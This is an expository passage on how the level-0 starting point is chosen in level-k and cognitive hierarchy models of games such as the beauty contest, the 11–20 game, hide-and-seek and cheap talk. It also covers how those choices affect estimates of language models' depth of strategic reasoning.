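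The next table compares these predictions with those of a Nash equilibrium and of GPT-4o. GPT-4o played the games both without extra instructions and with prompts describing different depths of strategic reasoning. Manning and Horton had weighted those prompts to match Arad and Rubinstein's data.

| Prediction | People who made the likeliest choice | People who made one of the three likeliest choices |
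|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy, uniform level-0 | 28.5% | 49.5% |
| Nash equilibrium | 30.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4o with strategic prompts | 24.3% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o without extra instructions | 16.8% | 39.1% |

Random guessing would match about 9 percent of choices, so the cognitive hierarchy benchmark did well at picking the most popular option. It did worse on likelihood, which takes the whole spread of predicted choices into account. On a geometric average, GPT-4o with strategic prompts gave people's actual choices 1.48 times as much probability as the benchmark did, but only 1.22 times as much as uniform play did. Uniform play therefore beat the benchmark by a factor of about 1.2 (1.48/1.22).

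That does not necessarily count against the anchor. With tau at 1.5, only 22 percent of players are at level 0, so any option that no higher level chooses gets 22 percent of the probability it would have under uniform play, and the model is penalized severely whenever somebody picks one. With tau at 0.73, in the middle of Wright and Leyton-Brown's interval, the figure would be 48 percent. When Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted tau to their own data instead of fixing it in advance, the same kind of model made the held-out choices about $10^{90}$ times as likely as uniform play did. The factor is so large because it multiplies over many choices. Their games were different, but 1.5 was probably too high for the people Manning and Horton recruited. Manning and Horton acknowledge that another value might have done better, and they added this benchmark after preregistering the rest of the analysis.

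### A baseline that hardly anybody plays

The main objection to uniform randomness is that it poorly describes people who don't think strategically. Somebody who ignores the other player still has reasons to prefer one option, such as a large or safe payoff. *General Social Agents* cites Stahl and Wilson's finding that random choice was the best explanation for at most one of their 40 subjects. Wright and Leyton-Brown note that richer level-0 rules have substantially improved predictions of human play. Language models asked for a number don't choose uniformly either.

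Uniform randomness is no more convincing as a belief about how an opponent plays. In the 11–20 game, a level-1 player with this belief thinks an unthinking opponent is as likely to ask for 11 shekels as for 20, even though 11 is the smallest sum on offer and wins the bonus only against a request for 12.

The usual reply is that the anchor is a modelling baseline that nobody has to play or believe in. This is a fair defence of some uses. An analyst who wants to rank several models on the same game needs a common reference point, and if the models all start from the same place, an error in the anchor often doesn't change the ranking. The uniform anchor also does no harm in a game like 11–20, where it leads to the same level-1 choice as the realistic one.

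The reply does not help to support a claim that a model took 1.25 steps of reasoning, because that claim is about where the model started as well as where it ended up. It also does not help in comparing people with language models if the two depart from uniform randomness in different ways.

### Noise that looks like shallow reasoning

Mistakes also count toward the level-0 share, so an erratic player can look like a shallow one. Suppose a language model always reasons two steps but gives a random answer in 30 percent of its responses. An analyst with no separate error term will put 30 percent of the responses at level 0 and 70 percent at level 2, for a mean of 1.4. If the share of random answers rises to 50 percent, the mean falls to 1.0, the same as for a model that reliably reasons one step. Raising the temperature could cause this drop without changing how the model reasons about its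 opponent.

The problem is worse in games where one action is best whatever the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both cooperated. Every level above 0 therefore defects, and level-0 players cooperate half the time. If a model cooperates in a share $q$ of its choices, with $q$ no higher than one half, the Poisson model without a cap gives

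$$q = \frac{e^{-\tau}}{2}, \qquad \tau = -\ln(2q)$$

A model that cooperates 5 percent of the time gets a tau of 2.3, and one that cooperates 20 percent of the time gets 0.9. Neither needed to predict its opponent, so in this game tau measures only how consistently the model defects. A model that always cooperates gets a tau of zero, the same as one that chooses at random.

Something like this may have happened in *CHBench*. In one condition, each model discussed the game with an adviser, another copy of the same model, before choosing. Estimated levels fell for five of the six models in both fits, and GPT-4o mini's Poisson estimate fell from 0.61 to 0.05. Liu and colleagues concluded that the conversations impaired strategic reasoning and suggested that they made the models more cooperative. Yet average payoffs rose in 29 of the 36 combinations of model and opponent. If the models were cooperating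 more, the Poisson fit would have treated some deliberate choices as random.

Adding an error rate doesn't always solve this. The level-k model that Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted to human data spreads mistakes evenly over the wrong actions, which makes them look much like uniform level-0 play, so the share of level-0 players could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 to 42 percent. With quantal responses, where mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, the range narrowed to 29 to 35 percent. Wright and Leyton-Brown accept that a high share could mean the model is wrong, but they think non-strategic behaviour is probably common because the share remained high after they had allowed for errors.

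## The case for a salient number or an obvious payoff

An unthinking player seems more likely to choose an option that stands out, so a salient level-0 avoids the main weakness of uniform randomness. Researchers who accept this argument usually start from 50 in the beauty contest and 20 in the 11–20 game. The case for 20 is stronger because a player has a reason to ask for it without considering the opponent, while nothing in the beauty contest makes 50 worth more than any other number.

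### Nagel's starting point

Nagel used 50 as the starting point only for the first of her four rounds, when players knew nothing about how the others would choose. After each round the experimenter wrote all the numbers and their average on a blackboard, and Nagel took that average as the natural starting point for the next round. By this measure, the most common depth stayed at two steps in every round. The median choice fell in the games with multipliers below 1, which would have looked like deeper reasoning if she had kept 50 throughout.

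First-round choices did not fall exactly on 33.3 and 22.2, so Nagel tested whether they clustered near those numbers. She compared the share of choices inside her windows with the share expected if people chose at random between step 0 and step 3. With each of her three multipliers (1/2, 2/3 and 4/3), more choices fell inside the windows than expected by chance, at the 5 percent significance level or better. Most choices were below 50 with multipliers of 1/2 and 2/3, and above 50 with 4/3.

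The agreement across multipliers is better evidence than the clusters near 33 and 22 alone. An analyst can usually find some anchor whose predicted steps match the clusters in a single game, but it is harder to find one number that works for three games.

### Three reasons for 50

The number 50 is the average of a uniform draw from 0 to 100, the midpoint of the range, and a round number. Researchers often treat these as one reason for choosing 50, because they all give the same anchor in the standard game.

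When players may name any number from 0 to 100, 50 is the average of a uniform draw, the midpoint of the range and a round number. Changing the numbers they may name would separate these three starting points. Suppose the options are only the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and then 20, 30 and so on up to 100. A uniform draw from these twenty options averages 29.75, but the midpoint is still 50. With a multiplier of 2/3, a level-1 player names 20 if she starts from the average and 30, the option nearest 33.3, if she starts from the midpoint. Or suppose the options are the whole numbers from 13 to 113. The average and the midpoint are then both 63, but 50 is still the rounder number. A level-1 player names 42 if she starts from 63 and 33 if she starts from 50.

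The reasons also differ in what they imply about individual non-strategic players. If these players draw uniformly, about one in a hundred choices should be exactly 50, while the other two reasons imply that 50 should be common. In Nagel's games with a multiplier of 1/2, 8 percent of choices were 50, far more than uniform draws would produce. But 50 is the highest possible target in that game, so some of those players may have reached it by calculation.

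A similar coincidence occurs in *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games* (Shapiro, Shi and Zillante, 2009). The game rewards players for choosing a number close both to an unknown quantity and to a fraction of the others' average choice, and gives each player two equally reliable estimates of the quantity. A level-0 player might pick a random number between the two estimates, or might ignore the other players and choose their best guess at the quantity. Under both rules, the average level-0 choice is halfway between the estimates, so a level-1 player makes the same choice under either.

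### The largest sure payment

Arad and Rubinstein call 20 the instinctive choice in their game. It is the most prominent number, and more money is better. It is also the largest guaranteed payment, so it suits a player who dislikes risk or doesn't want to think about the opponent. An analyst can identify this starting point by removing the bonus from the rules and seeing which request pays most.

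They ran the game in three versions. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11, which gives people one more reason to ask for 20. In the costless version, asking for 20 still pays 20 for certain, but every other choice pays 17 plus any bonus, so asking for 18 instead of 19 costs nothing. The table gives the percentage of subjects who chose each number.

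| Version | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (108 people) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Cycle (72 people) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 22 | 47 | 13 |
| Costless (53 people) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 21 | 40 | 15 |

Leaving errors aside, Arad and Rubinstein's fit to the basic version put 5 percent of subjects at level 0, 13 percent at level 1, 39 percent at level 2 and 43 percent at level 3. Subjects' written explanations support this reading for requests of 17 to 19. Almost everybody who asked for 18 or 19 described level-k reasoning, as did 77 percent of those who asked for 17. One person asked for 18, reasoning that many people would expect most others to ask for 20 and would therefore ask for 19. The explanations do not support assigning higher levels to lower requests, because people who asked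 for 11 to 16 often said they were guessing, and only one described 16 as a fourth step.

Among people who asked for 17, 18 or 19, the average level, counting from 20 as level 0, is 2.3 in the basic version and 1.5 in the cycle version. Arad and Rubinstein concluded that making 20 more prominent leads people to use fewer steps.

A uniform anchor reverses the conclusion. In the cycle version, asking for 20 pays 22 on average against a random opponent and asking for 19 pays 21, so level 1 asks for 20 and level 2 asks for 19. The same people then average 2.5 steps, slightly more than the 2.3 in the basic version, where both anchors give the same levels. Levels in the costless version also rise by one, because asking for 20 pays 20 against a random opponent and any other request pays 19 on average.

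Arad and Rubinstein's reading is more believable because subjects who explained their reasoning started from 20. But taking fewer steps does not necessarily mean that subjects were less able to reason. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that subjects saw how attractive 20 had become, expected many others to choose it, and undercut it once.

### Other numbers that stand out

Both games contain other salient numbers. In the beauty contest, 0 and 100 are the ends of the range. The instructions also mention two thirds, and two thirds of 100 is 66.7. In the 11–20 game, 11 is the bottom of the range, and 15 and 16 are in the middle. The table applies each reason to both games and shows how it would change the level assigned to a player who asked for 18.

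| Reason | Beauty contest | 11–20 game | Level of a request for 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the range | 50 | 15 or 16 | 7 or 8 |
| Top of the range | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| Bottom of the range | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Number suggested by the wording | 66.7 | 20, which appears twice | 2 |
| Largest sure payment | none | 20 | 2 |
| Uniform draw | 50 on average | every request equally likely | 2 |

None of the salience rules gives both of the usual starting points, 50 in the beauty contest and 20 in the 11–20 game. An analyst who chooses them is using two different rules, the midpoint in the first game and the maximum in the second. The uniform draw comes closest to the usual practice, since it averages 50 in the beauty contest and gives the same levels as starting from 20 in the basic 11–20 game.

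Before seeing any data, an analyst could defend 50 or 100 about equally well as the level-0 choice in the beauty contest, because a person who isn't thinking about the other players has no obvious reason to prefer the middle of the scale to its end. The case for 66.7 depends on how the player arrived at it. If the fraction in the instructions merely brought 67 to mind, the choice is non-strategic. If she worked out that the target cannot exceed 66.7, she has already considered what the others might choose, and treating her as level-0 misses a step of reasoning. Zero is as prominent as 100 but useless as a starting point, because two thirds of 0 is 0 and players at every level would choose it.

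In Nagel's games with a multiplier of 2/3, 6 percent of choices were 66 or 67, and only 10 percent were higher. Nagel suggests that players either ruled out the high numbers deliberately or started from a point that never led them to those numbers. The first explanation fits people who worked down from 100, and the second fits people who started from 50.

For the 11–20 game, 20 was the best level-0 starting point to choose in advance. The options are sums of money, so the midpoint has no particular attraction, and 11 is the smallest sum.

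### Choosing the anchor to fit

An analyst who may pick a different salient option in every game can pick the one that makes the model fit. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, write that without general rules for setting level-0, the approach resembles "doing theory with a dummy variable". This criticism applies in a mild form to Nagel's choice of 50. She had a reason for it in advance, but part of the case against 100 was that it fitted her data less well. The clusters that helped to rule out 100 are therefore not independent evidence for 50.

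The natural reply is to fix a rule first and test it on new games. Choosing the action with the largest sure payment is a good candidate, because it leaves the analyst little to decide. This is the best-worst-case rule from the previous section, so it is non-strategic under Wright and Leyton-Brown's definition.

Goeree and colleagues tested 20 as the level-0 choice in this way, although they exempted the 11–20 game from their complaint because that choice seemed obvious. They put the ten amounts in a row of boxes, always with 20 at the far right, and paid the bonus to a player who chose the box immediately to the left of the other player's. This is the original game when the amounts are in ascending order. The most extreme rearrangement runs from 19 down to 11, followed by 20. If level 0 chooses 20, level 1 chooses 11, level 2 chooses 12, and a player needs nine steps to reach 19.

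Many subjects chose 19 anyway. They are very unlikely to have reasoned nine steps, and with a uniform anchor they needed only one, as in the original game. The share choosing 20 also rose from 10 percent in the original order to 27 percent in the extreme one. The same 72 people played both games, so a fixed group of non-strategic players cannot explain the increase.

Goeree and colleagues fitted each anchor to the original game and used the results to predict choices in five others, including three with amounts from 1 to 10. A score of 0 means the predictions were no better than uniform randomness, and 100 means they matched the observed frequencies exactly.

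| Level-0 | Errors | Log-likelihood in the original game | Score in the five new games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | All options equally likely | −386.8 | 16.9 |
| Uniform | All options equally likely | −396.2 | 39.4 |
| 20 | Costly errors less likely | −373.6 | 60.1 |
| Uniform | Costly errors less likely | −372.7 | 48.5 |

With the simpler kind of error, an anchor of 20 fitted the original game better than the uniform anchor but predicted the new games much worse, so an analyst who chose by fit would have picked the anchor that predicted worse. With the other kind of error, the two anchors fitted about equally well and 20 predicted better, so the test doesn't show which anchor is right. A further model, which starts from uniform play and assumes that players expect others to make mistakes too, scored 81.3. Allowing for that expectation improved the predictions more than changing the anchor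 did.

*General Social Agents* also applied the rule to new games, in prompts for GPT-4o. Manning and Horton described a level-0 thinker as one who picks "the option with the most guaranteed money". They weighted a mixture of strategic prompts to fit the basic game, then tested it on the cycle and costless versions. Compared with GPT-4o without extra instructions, the mixture reduced the distance from the human distribution by 71 percent in the cycle version and 84 percent in the costless version. In four new games with smaller numbers, it reduced the error by 53 to 73 percent. Prompts that told the model always to pick a particular number could match people in one version but did not generalise. This supports using rules over hand-picked numbers, but it is only weak evidence for this particular rule, since the pure level-0 prompt made up just 6.5 percent of the mixture.

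A fixed rule for choosing level 0 sometimes gives no answer or an unhelpful one. In the beauty contest no number guarantees any payment, so a rule that picks the largest guaranteed payment cannot justify 50. In the Prisoner's Dilemma defecting gives the largest guaranteed payment, so level 0 already defects and defecting is not evidence of reasoning. Even a sensible starting point may not help if people aren't reasoning in levels. Shapiro and colleagues found that level-k models predicted well when players shared the same information and had a strong incentive to match others, as in the beauty contest, but much less well otherwise. Salience is even harder to define in advance when the options are labels, and Wolff (2017) found that none of six measures of salience agreed with the pattern assumed in a prominent level-k model.

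### From people to language models

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) gave the 11–20 game 1,000 times to each of eight language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all since replaced by newer models. They justified starting from 20 with the reasons Arad and Rubinstein had given for people, namely that 20 is the highest and most visible number and appeals to players who want to avoid risk or strategic thought. Counting from 20, they concluded that most of the models, which tended to ask for 19 or 20, reasoned about two levels less deeply than typical people.

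The models' own explanations cast doubt on that count. GPT-3.5 often asked for 12, 15 or 16, wrongly explaining that these were the highest requests sure to make a profit. It was apparently looking for the largest sure payment, yet counting down from 20 would credit it with four to eight steps of reasoning. Claude 3 Opus favoured high numbers out of fairness, explaining that they let the opponent gain more. Both Claude models sometimes misread the rule as giving the bonus to the player who asked for one shekel more. Under that rule, 20 is the best response to an expected 19, so a request that looks like level 0 may have involved reasoning about the opponent. Gao and colleagues warn that such explanations don't always match what a model does, but these don't support the idea that the models started where people do.

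We can infer little about the starting point from the choices alone. GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87 percent of Manning and Horton's 1,000 runs of the basic game, which fits one step from 20 and one step from uniform randomness equally well. People asked for 19 more often in the cycle version, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their answers. A model that already asked for 19 almost every time could hardly have asked for it more often, so the lack of change is weak evidence that 20 is less salient to models than to people.

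There are still some reasons to use a human anchor. Language models learn from human writing, so the numbers that stand out to people may also stand out to the models, though an experimenter would have to check this. The argument for starting from the largest sure payment applies if the model understands the rules and treats the payoffs in the prompt as its goal.

The case for a salient number or an obvious payoff is strongest when the prompt says the other players are people. A model that reasons well should then base its level-0 belief on what unthinking people do, even if its own level-0 action, the answer it would give without reflection, is different. Arad and Rubinstein told each subject that the opponent was a student in the same class. Gao and colleagues' prompt mentions only "another player", who could be a person or another model.

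Models' familiarity with the beauty contest complicates the use of 50 as the level-0 starting point. When Gao and colleagues asked models to reproduce each game's instructions, the models succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of attempts for the beauty contest and almost never for the 11–20 game. A model that names 33 may therefore be repeating a well-known answer rather than taking two thirds of 50. This was less of a problem for the 11–20 game in 2024, but Gao and colleagues warn that a later model could memorise that game too, along with their published results.

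## Anchors in games with labels or messages

In number games, an analyst can start from a midpoint, an average or the largest sure payment, but hide-and-seek games have none of these. One player hides an object in one of several labelled boxes, and the other opens one box. The seeker wins if the object is there, and otherwise the hider wins. No box is worth more than another, so the boxes differ only in their labels and positions.

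The best-known version of the hide-and-seek game has four boxes in a row, labelled A, B, A and A. In equilibrium, both players choose each box a quarter of the time. In experiments by Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller in the 1990s, both hiders and seekers favoured the third box, the A in the middle. Seekers favoured it more strongly than hiders, so they won more often than in equilibrium.

A uniform anchor can't explain this. Every box is equally good against a random opponent, so a level-1 player who breaks ties evenly also chooses at random, and so does every level above. In 2007, Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri proposed a level-0 that favours boxes that stand out, whether it is hiding or seeking. They assumed that the middle A stands out least and that the two end boxes stand out equally. They compared versions in which either the ends or the B stood out most, and the ends fitted the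 data better.

| Level | Hider chooses | Seeker chooses | Estimated share of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | an end most often, the middle A least | an end most often, the middle A least | 0% (assumed) |
| 1 | middle A | either end | 19% |
| 2 | B or middle A | middle A | 32% |
| 3 | anything but middle A | B or middle A | 24% |
| 4 | either end | anything but middle A | 25% |

With ties split evenly, the model predicts that 35 percent of hiders and 44 percent of seekers choose the middle A. It therefore reproduces both the box's popularity and the difference between the roles. Level-1 hiders go where a level-0 seeker is least likely to look, and level-2 seekers look for them there.

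Hargreaves Heap and colleagues doubt that this fit is much of an achievement. They classify results by the hiders' favourite option, the seekers' favourite and which role has the stronger favourite, treating the two ends as one option. That gives 18 possible patterns, and plausible versions of Crawford and Iriberri's model can produce seven of them. They also question the assumption that the ends stand out, because the experiment cited for it found that people choosing from a row of identical items tend to avoid the ends.

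### One level-0 for several games

Hargreaves Heap and colleagues also tested whether the same level-0 starting point works across different games with the same labels. They added a coordination game, in which both players win if they choose the same box, and a discoordination game, in which both win if they choose different ones. Each row had four or eight boxes, including one odd one out, such as "love" beside "hate", "detest" and "dislike". A level-0 player who responds only to the labels should behave the same way in all these games.

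In a coordination game, every level above 0 copies the most likely choice of the level below, so the box most people choose must also be level-0's favourite. The test therefore needs no prior assumption about whether the odd box attracts level-0 players. Most people chose the odd box in 35 of the 36 rows, and Hargreaves Heap and colleagues dropped the other row. Level-0's favourite then determines the predicted choices in the other roles.

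| Level | Coordinator | Discoordinator | Hider | Seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | odd box | another | another | odd box |
| 2 | odd box | odd box | another | another |
| 3 | odd box | another | odd box | another |
| 4 | odd box | odd box | odd box | odd box |

At every level, at least one of the last three roles chooses the odd box, so if the mix of levels is the same in each role, the odd box should get at least a third of the choices, averaged over those roles. Mistakes lower this minimum a little, and Hargreaves Heap and colleagues used the coordination games to estimate how often players make them. They had 200 people play hide-and-seek and another 80 play the other two games.

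| Percentage choosing the odd box | Four boxes | Eight boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinators | 79.0 | 76.0 |
| Discoordinators | 22.8 | 15.4 |
| Hiders | 15.0 | 8.6 |
| Seekers | 27.5 | 25.3 |
| Average of the last three roles | 21.8 | 16.4 |
| Predicted minimum, allowing for mistakes | 31.0 | 27.6 |

The averages fall well short of the minimum. The theory also implies that the number of boxes should make almost no difference within a role, yet discoordinators and hiders chose the odd box significantly less often when there were eight boxes. This second prediction follows from the theory even if hiders and seekers reason to different depths, so a difference in depth between roles can't reconcile the theory with the result. The test covers only the strict level-k model, not the cognitive hierarchy model.

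A defender of level-k could let level-0 vary between games. Crawford and colleagues' survey leaves room for this by describing level-0 as "a strategically naïve initial assessment of others' likely responses to the game". But apart from the labels, a player in any of these roles has no reason to prefer one box to another. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues argue that it is hard to see how level-0 could treat hiders and seekers differently without using some strategic feature of the game, and strategy is supposed to enter only at the higher levels.

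### Measuring salience

In *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, Wolff measured which boxes stand out instead of assuming it. He asked 405 people to click on any of the four boxes, with no game attached, which gives the level-0 action. Other people guessed how those clicks were distributed, which comes closer to a level-0 belief. Some guessed without having seen a game, and others right after playing one.

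| Percentage of clicks, actual or guessed | First A | B | Middle A | Last A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 21 | 38 | 35 | 6 |
| Guesses, no game | 21 | 41 | 22 | 15 |
| Guesses after hide-and-seek | 19 | 39 | 24 | 18 |
| Guesses after a coordination game | 19 | 50 | 18 | 14 |
| Guesses after a discoordination game | 20 | 37 | 24 | 19 |

B stood out most by every measure, and the middle A never came last. The pattern Crawford and Iriberri assumed therefore looks wrong, at least for these participants in Germany. The guesses hardly differed between hiders and seekers, but they shifted after a coordination game, which gives some support to the idea that level-0 beliefs vary between games.

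Wolff then refitted Crawford and Iriberri's model to their data, using the measured clicks as level-0. The log-likelihood fell from −1564 to −1635, barely better than the −1641 obtained with equal probabilities. The fit also put 21 percent of players at level 1, none at level 2 and 79 percent at level 3, which is hard to believe. The log-likelihood rose to −1570 when he used the guesses made after hide-and-seek and let players who were indifferent between boxes favour the more salient ones. So the measured anchor can work in this game, but only with a different rule for ties.

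New games with the same four boxes were a harder test for Crawford and Iriberri's model. In the coordination game, it predicts that everybody chooses one of the ends, but 69 percent of people chose B. Wolff reports that it also failed in the discoordination game, where it predicted that people would choose the four boxes 28, 22, 22 and 28 percent of the time, and they chose them 15, 26, 40 and 18 percent of the time.

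That prediction seems to treat B and the middle A as equally good choices for level 1. If the middle A is level-0's rarest choice, as Crawford and Iriberri assumed, all level-1 and level-3 players should choose it. With their estimated shares, the prediction becomes 19, 19, 43 and 19 percent, which is close to what people did. Their anchor then works in two games where at least one player wants to avoid the other, but fails badly when both want to meet. Wolff's revised model correctly predicts the most popular choice in the coordination game but not in the discoordination game, even when each person's own guesses serve as their level-0.

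### Truthful senders and trusting receivers

In a cheap-talk game, the labels are messages. A sender knows something the receiver doesn't and sends a message, which need not be true and doesn't directly affect payoffs. The receiver then acts.

Suppose an object is equally likely to be in the left box or the right box. A sender sees where it is and says "left" or "right" to a receiver, who then opens one box and earns 10 for finding the object. If their interests are opposed, the sender earns 10 when the receiver opens the wrong box.

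In this game, a uniform anchor can't distinguish levels of reasoning if indifferent players choose at random. If a level-0 sender says "left" or "right" at random, the message carries no information, and a level-1 receiver earns 5 on average whichever box they open. If a level-0 receiver opens a box at random, a level-1 sender has no reason to prefer either message. Both level-1 players therefore choose at random, as do players at every higher level.

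In games with messages, the usual anchor is the literal meaning of the message. The level-0 sender tells the truth and the level-0 receiver believes it. Crawford (2003) used this kind of anchor to model lies about intentions, and Cai and Wang (2006) and Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) used one to analyse sender-receiver experiments. A literal anchor resembles a salience anchor, because the literal reading of a message stands out even when nobody has a reason to trust it.

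With opposed interests, the levels are as follows.

| Level | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | tells the truth | believes the message |
| 1 | lies | believes the message |
| 2 | lies | does the opposite |
| 3 | tells the truth | does the opposite |
| 4 | tells the truth | believes the message |

Senders at levels 1 and 2 expect the receiver to believe them, so they lie. Senders at levels 3 and 4 expect the receiver to do the opposite of what they say, so they tell the truth. The pattern then repeats, with lies at levels 5 and 6. A truthful message fits level 0, 3 or 4, so the analyst can't identify the sender's level from the message alone.

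The count also depends on how the analyst numbers the receivers. In the table, a level-2 receiver responds to a level-1 sender. If a receiver instead has the same level as the sender they respond to, senders alternate between truth and lies from one level to the next, so a truthful message fits level 0, 2 or 4.

The cognitive hierarchy model removes the ambiguity for typical values of tau. When tau is 1.5, players at levels 0 and 1 make up 56 percent of all receivers and a larger share of the receivers any given sender expects to face. Because these receivers believe what they hear, every sender above level 0 lies, and only level-0 senders tell the truth. Higher-level senders start telling the truth only when tau exceeds about 1.7.

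When the players' interests are aligned, so that both earn 10 if the receiver finds the object, the sender tells the truth and the receiver believes it at every level. A sender who reasons deeply about the receiver sends the same message as one who doesn't reason at all, so the game gives no information about depth of reasoning.

### A language model that stays truthful

Suppose an experimenter runs this game on a language model, first with aligned interests and then with opposed ones, and the model tells the truth both times. The model may have failed to reason about the receiver, as a level-0 sender would, but a level-3 or level-4 sender would behave the same way. The model may also have missed the change in payoffs.

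Another possibility is that its developer trained it to be honest. Suppose a sender dislikes lying as much as losing *c* points, and believes that the receiver will trust the message with probability *b*. Lying is worth 10*b* − *c* and telling the truth is worth 10(1 − *b*), so the sender lies only if

$$b > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{20}$$

With *c* at 4, the sender lies only if they are more than 70 percent sure that the receiver will trust the message. With *c* at 10 or more, the sender never lies, however well they predict the receiver. A level-k analysis that treats the payoffs in the prompt as the model's only goal would classify this restraint as shallow reasoning or, less plausibly, as three or four steps of reasoning.

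Having the same model play the receiver would help separate these explanations. Opening a box isn't a lie, so a preference for honest speech shouldn't affect the choice. If a model tells the truth as a sender but, as a receiver, does the opposite of what a sender with opposing interests says, it has probably considered the sender's motives. If it believes the message, the result is less clear, because receivers at levels 0, 1 and 4 all believe it.

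The experimenter could also tell the sender that the receiver believes every message. A sender who told the truth only because they expected distrust should then lie, while one who objects to lying should still tell the truth. Replacing "left" and "right" with meaningless symbols would remove the objection to lying, but also the literal meaning that serves as the anchor.

### What stands out to language models

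An analyst who uses a salience anchor assumes they know what stands out to the player. An experimenter can check this assumption for a language model by asking it to choose an option when matching another player earns nothing. Two studies from 2026 included such a condition.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 people and 16 language models to name something in each of 12 categories, such as a city or a flower. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the picking condition, any valid answer would do. In the coordination condition, people tried to match another person's answer, and language models tried to match another language model's. The table gives the most common answer in six of the categories, with its percentage.

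| Category | People, picking | Language models, picking | People, coordinating | Language models, coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Paris, 14 | Tokyo, 45 | New York, 50 | Paris, 53 |
| Car maker | Ford, 29 | Toyota, 92 | Ford, 47 | Toyota, 98 |
| Letter | A, 42 | A, 27 | A, 73 | E, 50 |
| Month | April, 12 | January, 23 | November, 36 | January, 51 |
| Flower | rose, 49 | rose, 71 | rose, 84 | rose, 94 |
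| Character trait | honesty, 18 | empathy, 28 | honesty, 32 | honesty, 57 |

People and language models shared a favourite in only five of the 12 categories when picking and in four when coordinating. Some differences have simple explanations. The people answered on 24 November, which probably made November stand out, and E is the most common letter in English text. Two runs of the same model gave the same answer 58 percent of the time when picking, compared with 14 percent for two people.

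In a level-k model of coordination, every higher level copies level-0's favourite answer. Yet the language models' overall favourite changed between picking and coordinating in six of the 12 categories. For a positive number, for example, it changed from 7 to 1. The models may expect an unthinking player to choose something other than what they pick themselves, or they may coordinate by something other than level-k reasoning. Some of the changes may also come from the wording of the prompts instead of the incentive to match, because only the coordination prompt told the models to think thoroughly before answering.

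A third condition rewarded players for giving different answers. People then agreed only 4 percent of the time, but two runs of the same language model still agreed 27 percent of the time. When asked for a letter, the models chose Q 33 percent of the time. They were avoiding the obvious letters and often chose the same unusual one. Level-1 players trying to give different answers have the same problem when they all choose whatever they think a level-0 player is least likely to choose.

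In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The picking prompt told the model that its earnings depended only on its own decision. The agreement score is about 1 for random choice and 5 for perfect agreement on a five-option question. On the Nottingham questions, people's average score rose from 1.20 when picking to 2.18 when coordinating. Llama models rose only from 2.21 to 2.50 and Qwen models from 1.99 to 2.14, so the incentive to match made much less difference to their scores.

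On several of the Nottingham questions, language models used cues that people probably wouldn't. When asked to coordinate on one of five places, most people chose Florida, while the models tended to choose the first option listed. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people often chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. People coordinated on winning money, while the models most often chose winning chocolate.

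These mismatches don't necessarily mean that the models misjudged people. In the coordination prompt, the models' partner was another language model, whereas the people had human partners. Agreement improved when Aharon and colleagues told the models that they and their partners were from Nottingham. On a question about times of the week, the models then chose Saturday night in nearly all cases, as most people had. But this prompt both made the partner a person and added a cultural cue, so either change could explain the improvement.

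An analyst who uses a human anchor for a label game could easily misjudge a language model's level. Suppose a model plays hide-and-seek with car makers as the labels and looks under Toyota. This is a level-1 choice if the model expects an unthinking hider to choose Toyota, but it fits level 2 or 3 if the model expects that hider to choose Ford, as people tend to. Telling the model who its opponent is may not settle which choice it expects. When Ballestero and colleagues described the partner as "another person" instead of another language model, average agreement rates hardly changed, though we can't tell from those rates alone whether the models moved towards the answers people give.

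## The case for the model's own default answer

The usual level-0 anchors of 50 and 20 are based on experiments with people and on arguments about what people want. A language model's unreflective answer may be a different number because, although the model learned from human text, its developer has usually trained it further. If models pick Toyota where people pick Ford, for example, counting from a human anchor can include reasoning steps the model never took. The obvious remedy is to find out what the model answers when it isn't reasoning about other players, and to count from there.

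Suppose a model answers 28 in a beauty contest with a multiplier of 2/3, and answers 42 whenever it is asked for a number from 0 to 100 outside any game. Two thirds of 42 is 28, so the model is exactly one step from its own default. An anchor of 50 would put it at level 1.43, which is hard to interpret as an amount of reasoning.

Measuring the default also leaves the analyst less to decide. She doesn't have to argue whether 50 stands out more than 100, and she gets a distribution of answers instead of a single number. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* describes a similar approach in an earlier experiment with people, which used messages between teammates to identify the non-strategic players. They made up about a fifth of the subjects, and their choices were not uniform.

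The argument also has to assume that the model expects unthinking opponents to give the same default answer it would. A level-1 player responds to what it believes level-0 players will do, and without this assumption, the default answer shows only what the model itself would do at level 0.

### Four ways to find the default

An experimenter can look for the default in at least four ways, and each leaves something in place that can shape the answer.

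| Method | What the model reads | What can still shape the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No game | A request for a number in the same range | Ideas about which numbers look random |
| Payoffs removed | The players and the options, but no prize | Guesses about the missing prize |
| No reasoning | The full rules, and an instruction to answer at once | Memorised answers and unwritten calculation |
| Base model | A text about the game that stops just before the choice | The kind of document the text resembles |

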